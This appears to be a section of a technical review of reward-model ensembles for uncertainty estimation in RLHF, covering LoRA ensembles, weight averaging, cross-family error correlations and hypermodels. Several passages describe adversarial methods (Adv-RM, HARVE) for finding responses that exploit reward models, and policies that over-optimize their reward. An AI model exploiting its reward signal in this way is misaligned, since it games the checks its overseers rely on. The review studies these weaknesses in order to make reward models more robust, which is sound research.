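In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary adapter ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly. They suspected that the adapters were too alike because each one learns only a small change to the same weights, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between adapters.

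In an adapter's pair of thin matrices, A has r rows, each of which picks out one direction of the layer's input, and B turns the r results into a change in the output. Stack the A matrices of all N members to get a matrix S with Nr rows. If the members are identical, at most r of those rows are independent. If the members have nothing in common, all Nr can be. The number of independent rows changes only in jumps, which makes it hard to optimize, so Zhai and colleagues use the nuclear norm ‖S‖*, the sum of the matrix's singular values, as a smooth substitute. For one layer and one comparison, the quantity to maximize is

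ln σ(r̄(x, chosen) − r̄(x, rejected)) + λ · ‖S‖* / ‖S‖F,

where r̄ is the average of the members' rewards and λ sets the strength of the diversity term. The Frobenius norm ‖S‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by it stops the term from growing merely because the weights grow.

If two members have one row each and both rows are (1, 0), the diversity term is 1. If one row is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), it is 1.41. But the term also increases with variety inside a member. Two identical members that each have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) also score 1.41, although their predictions never differ.

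Different weights need not lead to different predictions. A useful difference would be for one member to score answers by length and another by the number of facts. They would agree on training texts where long answers contain more facts, but disagree about a long answer with few facts. But a member can also raise the diversity term by using directions that hardly vary in real text, which changes no prediction. For image classifiers, Şuteu and Şerban found that differences in members' scaling factors closely tracked differences in their predictions as the amount of diversity varied, with a correlation of about 0.85. Less encouragingly, they also cite a finding that the members of BatchEnsemble, an older method that gives each member a very small modification of shared weights, barely differ in their predictions at moderate scale.

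The first part of the objective also has a weakness. It depends only on the average reward, so the labels do not force the members to agree. If the average puts the chosen response one point ahead, two members that each give it a lead of 1 fit the label exactly as well as two members that give it leads of 4 and −2. Disagreement could therefore stay high even on comparisons for which the team has plenty of data.

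The measured gains were small. With five adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the diversity term raised accuracy on human judgments of helpfulness from 71.0% to 72.0%. With a much smaller model on summaries, accuracy was 69.7% with or without the term. Calibration error improved slightly on the first task and not on the second. The reported values, between 0.48 and 0.52, are far above the 0.10 typical of the ETH comparison, probably because Zhai and colleagues rescaled the rewards before measuring calibration.

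The better evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where disagreement between ordinary adapters rose quickly while the language model was still improving. This made it hard to tell good responses from those of a model that had over-optimized the reward. With the diversity term, disagreement rose gradually throughout, and subtracting it from the reward prevented the decline seen when the language model trained on the average reward alone. But the final comparison was with a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the diversity term.

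The adapters have only 1.25% as many parameters as Llama 2, but computing the singular values adds training time. Zhai and colleagues did not check whether disagreement predicted errors on individual comparisons or use it to select labels.

### Averaging the weights of several runs

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, varied the fine-tuning runs instead. They fine-tuned up to ten reward models from one pretrained network, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. They also started different reward models from different checkpoints of an earlier run that trained the network to write summaries. They then averaged the weights of all the models to get a single reward model.

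Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually produces a network that works badly. Suppose a reward model has two hidden units, one that measures accuracy and has an output weight of +1, and one that measures repetition and has an output weight of −1. A second model has the same two units in the opposite order, so it gives every text the same reward as the first. In the averaged network, both units measure a mixture of accuracy and repetition, and both output weights are zero, so every reward is zero. Models fine-tuned from one network avoid this problem because their units keep the same roles.

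We can make the condition more precise. Let two members have weights w + δ and w − δ. For small δ their predictions are approximately

f(w) ± g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the output and H describes its curvature. Half the gap between the members' predictions is g · δ. The average of the predictions differs from the prediction of the averaged network by ½ δᵀHδ. Averaging therefore works when the curvature term is small, even if g · δ is not. Linear heads on one frozen backbone have no curvature, so a team could average them exactly however much they disagreed.

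The success of *WARM* thus suggests that the members' diversity is limited because they stay in a region where the output responds almost linearly to the weights, so they can differ only through the gradient they share. It does not show that they all make the same predictions. For every pair of members that Ramé and colleagues tested, the averaged model was about as accurate as an ensemble of the two. The gain over the separate members was larger when the learning rates or starting checkpoints differed, though all the accuracies lay within about one percentage point of each other. To keep the runs close enough, they first trained one linear head on the frozen backbone and used it to initialize every member. Gleave and Irving had used random heads to make the members differ.

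Averaging the members' weights also reduces the influence of features that only some of them learned. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues show that a feature learned in a fraction p of the runs keeps a weight of p in an ensemble but only p² in the averaged network. A quirk found in one run out of five therefore has a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the averaged network. This helped when they swapped a quarter of the training labels. The averaged model memorized fewer of the false labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar models. A feature that every run learned has p = 1 and keeps its full weight either way. They warn that if every member judges summaries mainly by length, the averaged model probably will too.

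In reinforcement learning, a language model trained with an average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the large language model that had labeled the training data. To limit computation, the ensembles in these tests had only two members, and they did worse than a reward model made by averaging the weights of two models.

The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it provides no spread of scores from which to estimate uncertainty. A team could keep the separate runs for choosing labels and use the averaged model for rewards, though Ramé and colleagues did not test this.

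### Members from different model families

Combining reward models from different developers varies the pretraining data and architecture as well as the seed, and some of the models' faults do differ. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the inner workings of reward models, includes a comparison of two open models in which Skywork gave lower rewards for confident wording and formatting, while ArmoRM gave higher rewards for both. The two models would disagree about a response that owed its score to either feature. Both strongly penalized flattery, so their disagreement would reveal little about mistakes in scoring it. These differences may come from the preference data as much as from the pretraining.

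*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models from five families on pairs of a good answer and an altered one designed to exploit the model. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and their weak points varied. On hedge stripping, one type of alteration, a GRM model chose correctly in only 21% of pairs and a FsfairX model in 40%, so both must have chosen wrongly in at least 39%. Both models have Llama backbones, so this is not a clean test of separate families.

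The most favorable result concerns written answers rather than rewards. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They sampled several answers from each and defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as

average similarity among its own answers − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers.

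If a model always answers "1912", the first term is 1. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to "1912", the uncertainty is 0.7. If they also answer "1912", the uncertainty is zero, even if the date is wrong.

Among the 5% of answers where a model was most self-consistent, this measure was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, so it could identify errors that repeated sampling from one model would miss. The difference shrank where the model's own answers varied more. The measure was most informative in tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. Many preference comparisons have no such answer, and two reward models may disagree about them because they weigh brevity and completeness differently. Hamidieh and colleagues did not choose data to label.

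### Correlated errors between families

Two large studies from 2025 measured how independent language models from different developers are. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answered wrongly.

| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
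|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models agreed more if they shared a developer or an architecture, but most of the agreement remained when they shared neither. In the Hugging Face data, the statistical fit puts agreement at about 54% for two models of average accuracy with the same developer and architecture, and about 40% for two that share neither. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, the fit puts agreement at about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

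Some wrong options are more likely to be chosen than others, but the random baseline assumes they are all equally likely. This hardly matters for an ensemble, because disagreement does not reveal a mistake that every member tends to make. Errors in the answer key matter more, because accurate models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, which is closer to what a reward model does. They subtracted human ratings from each model's ratings and correlated the differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. If five reward models had errors with that correlation and a variance of 1, their disagreement would be 0.35 and the squared error of their average would be 0.72. The true correlation between the models' mistakes is probably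 lower, because any inconsistency in the human ratings affects every model's differences.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, half of the possible excess has occurred, so the similarity score is

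(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Their full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes became more alike as accuracy increased, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

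These results fit the error correlations that the 2026 studies found between judges from different families. Members from several families should still disagree more than fine-tuned copies of one network, but knowing who developed two models doesn't reliably predict how much they will disagree. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A team could instead measure how correlated the models' errors are on comparisons it has already labeled. Running several backbones takes several times as much compute as running one. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of different backbones selects better labels.

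### Searching for texts that split the members

The members of an ensemble may agree on ordinary responses and still differ sharply on unusual ones. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find those unusual responses. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, R₁ and R₂. When R₁ scores a response above the usual level for its prompt, the attacking language model receives

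R₁ − λR₂,

and otherwise it receives a much lower reward. It therefore learns to write text that R₁ overrates and R₂ rejects.

In the controlled version, both reward models started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and differed only in the order of their training data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training labels and the true scores. On all 128 test prompts, the attacker produced a response that R₁ scored above average but the 70-billion-parameter model scored in about the bottom 2.5%. So two reward models that share a backbone can disagree about serious errors if someone searches for texts that expose those errors.

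Maximizing disagreement alone worked poorly in this search. Bukharin and colleagues normally set λ between 8 and 12, which puts most of the weight on a low score from R₂. When the two rewards had equal weight, so that the attacker only maximized the difference between them, the success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16%. Both models may give a response a high score and differ only in how high it is.

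Bukharin and colleagues also correlated their uncertainty measure with the true score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacker's. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against using disagreement to measure uncertainty than it seems, because the true score measures the quality of the response, and a reward model can be wrong about a good response or right about a bad one. The correlation for the attacker's responses may overstate how well the measure works, since the attacker had learned to produce responses that score high on it.

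The attack also worked on three leading reward models. For two of them, R₂ was a 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron reward model. The third was that Llama-Nemotron model itself, with an in-house model as R₂. Human annotators confirmed 79% to 100% of the sampled errors. One of the attacked models gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the other to answers without punctuation.

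To repair such faults, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, automatically labeled the ordinary ones as better, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Reinforcement learning with the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. It was also more stable than reinforcement learning with a method that adds comparisons between responses to unrelated prompts, so the choice of examples mattered. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding many more of the attacker's responses made the results worse, perhaps because they were too similar to each other.

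This is close to selecting comparisons by disagreement, except that no rater labels them. The automatic label is safe only for text that is obviously bad, so a team would still need people to judge between two decent answers. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot find a bad response that both reward models score highly.

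Adv-RM changes the training data but does not require the members to disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains eight reward models, all built on Llama 3 8B, so that the share of members preferring a response matches the share of human annotators who prefer it. The members ranked new responses in clearly different ways, so reward models with a common backbone can disagree when their training requires it.

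That disagreement would be misleading for choosing which comparisons to label. If 60% of annotators prefer response A, three of five members should prefer A and two should prefer B. If the members are confident, the mutual information is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum, even though the split is already known and another label would add almost no information. The design represents aleatoric uncertainty as differences between members, which is useful for serving people with different tastes, but BALD is meant to exclude aleatoric uncertainty when selecting comparisons.

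### Hypermodels

A hypermodel, which Gleave and Irving suggested as a substitute for thousands of members, generates each member's weights from random noise. In the simplest version, the weights of a linear head are

w = μ + Mε,

where μ is an average head, ε is a short list of random numbers and M is a trained matrix. Each draw of ε gives a new member. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers and ten random inputs, the hypermodel stores 11,000 numbers, as many as 11 ordinary heads. During training, each draw needs its own perturbation of the labels or its own prior, so that the members imitate an ensemble whose members learned from different data.

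If ε has independent entries with variance 1, the predicted reward difference for a comparison whose embeddings differ by d has variance dᵀMMᵀd. A team can compute this without drawing any members, which removes the sampling error of a small ensemble. But the heads vary along only ten directions of the embedding, so they agree completely about comparisons whose embeddings differ entirely within the other 990. With ten random inputs, a hypermodel for a whole backbone would need 11 times as many parameters as the backbone.

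Gleave and Irving did not test the idea on reward models, with or without label selection. Their figures suggest the benefit would be modest. On the earlier estimate, an unlimited number of similar members would raise the correlation between disagreement and error only from 0.36 to about 0.38. To do much better, a hypermodel would have to produce more varied members, not just more of them.

### The objection to forced diversity

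Forcing ensemble members to differ can make them perform worse without helping to identify their errors. Şuteu and Şerban cite a 2024 study by Abe and colleagues, which found that training large networks to make different predictions harmed their performance.

This can happen because probabilities near 0 or 1 leave little room for members to differ without changing their average. Suppose two members both give the correct response a probability of 0.9. They can move apart to 1.0 and 0.8 and keep the same average. A gap of 0.4 is impossible at that average, since no probability exceeds 1. The highest average possible with that gap is 0.8, from probabilities of 1.0 and 0.6, which raises the loss from 0.105 to 0.223. At an average of 0.5, the same gap does not change the loss. A training term that enforces equal diversity everywhere therefore raises the loss most where the ensemble was confident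 and right. The effect may be smaller for reward models than for image classifiers, because raters disagree so often that many correct probabilities are far from 1.

A diversity term may not improve label selection, because the disagreement it adds need not fall on the comparisons that the ensemble gets wrong. Adding the same amount to every comparison leaves their ranking unchanged, and adding different amounts for reasons unrelated to error makes the ranking worse. If the added disagreement varied as much between comparisons as the original, a correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error would drop to about 0.25.

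Şuteu and Şerban reply that the best amount of diversity lies between none and the maximum. They use a result by Wood and colleagues, which splits an ensemble's expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

More diversity lowers the loss only if the other two parts of the loss rise by less. When Şuteu and Şerban varied the diversity of an image classifier, an intermediate setting gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration. They note that their method acts on weights, whereas Abe and colleagues studied methods that push predictions apart. This distinction is only a partial answer, because the limit on probabilities applies however the members came to differ. Fixed random priors avoid more of the problem, because training on the labels cancels their effect where data is plentiful.

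Mukherjee and colleagues trained five adapter heads on a frozen text encoder, giving them different dropout rates and different ways of condensing a text into one embedding. Few comparisons cover both accuracy and the ability to locate errors, but theirs does. The table compares these heads with five separately trained models.

| Texts | Accuracy, separate models | Accuracy, varied heads | Correlation with mistakes, separate models | Correlation with mistakes, varied heads |
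|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 71.1% | 68.2% | 0.201 | 0.251 |
| Emotions | 48.2% | 45.3% | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| Hate speech | 74.5% | 72.1% | 0.195 | 0.234 |

The varied heads were two to three points less accurate on all three tasks, but their disagreement predicted mistakes somewhat better. The frozen encoder may explain the lower accuracy, and the two systems differ in other ways, so either result could have a cause other than the variety of the heads. On the restaurant reviews, both correlations are still far below the possible maximum of about 0.8. Mukherjee and colleagues used the estimates to decide which of the model's intermediate predictions to correct, rather than which new examples to label.
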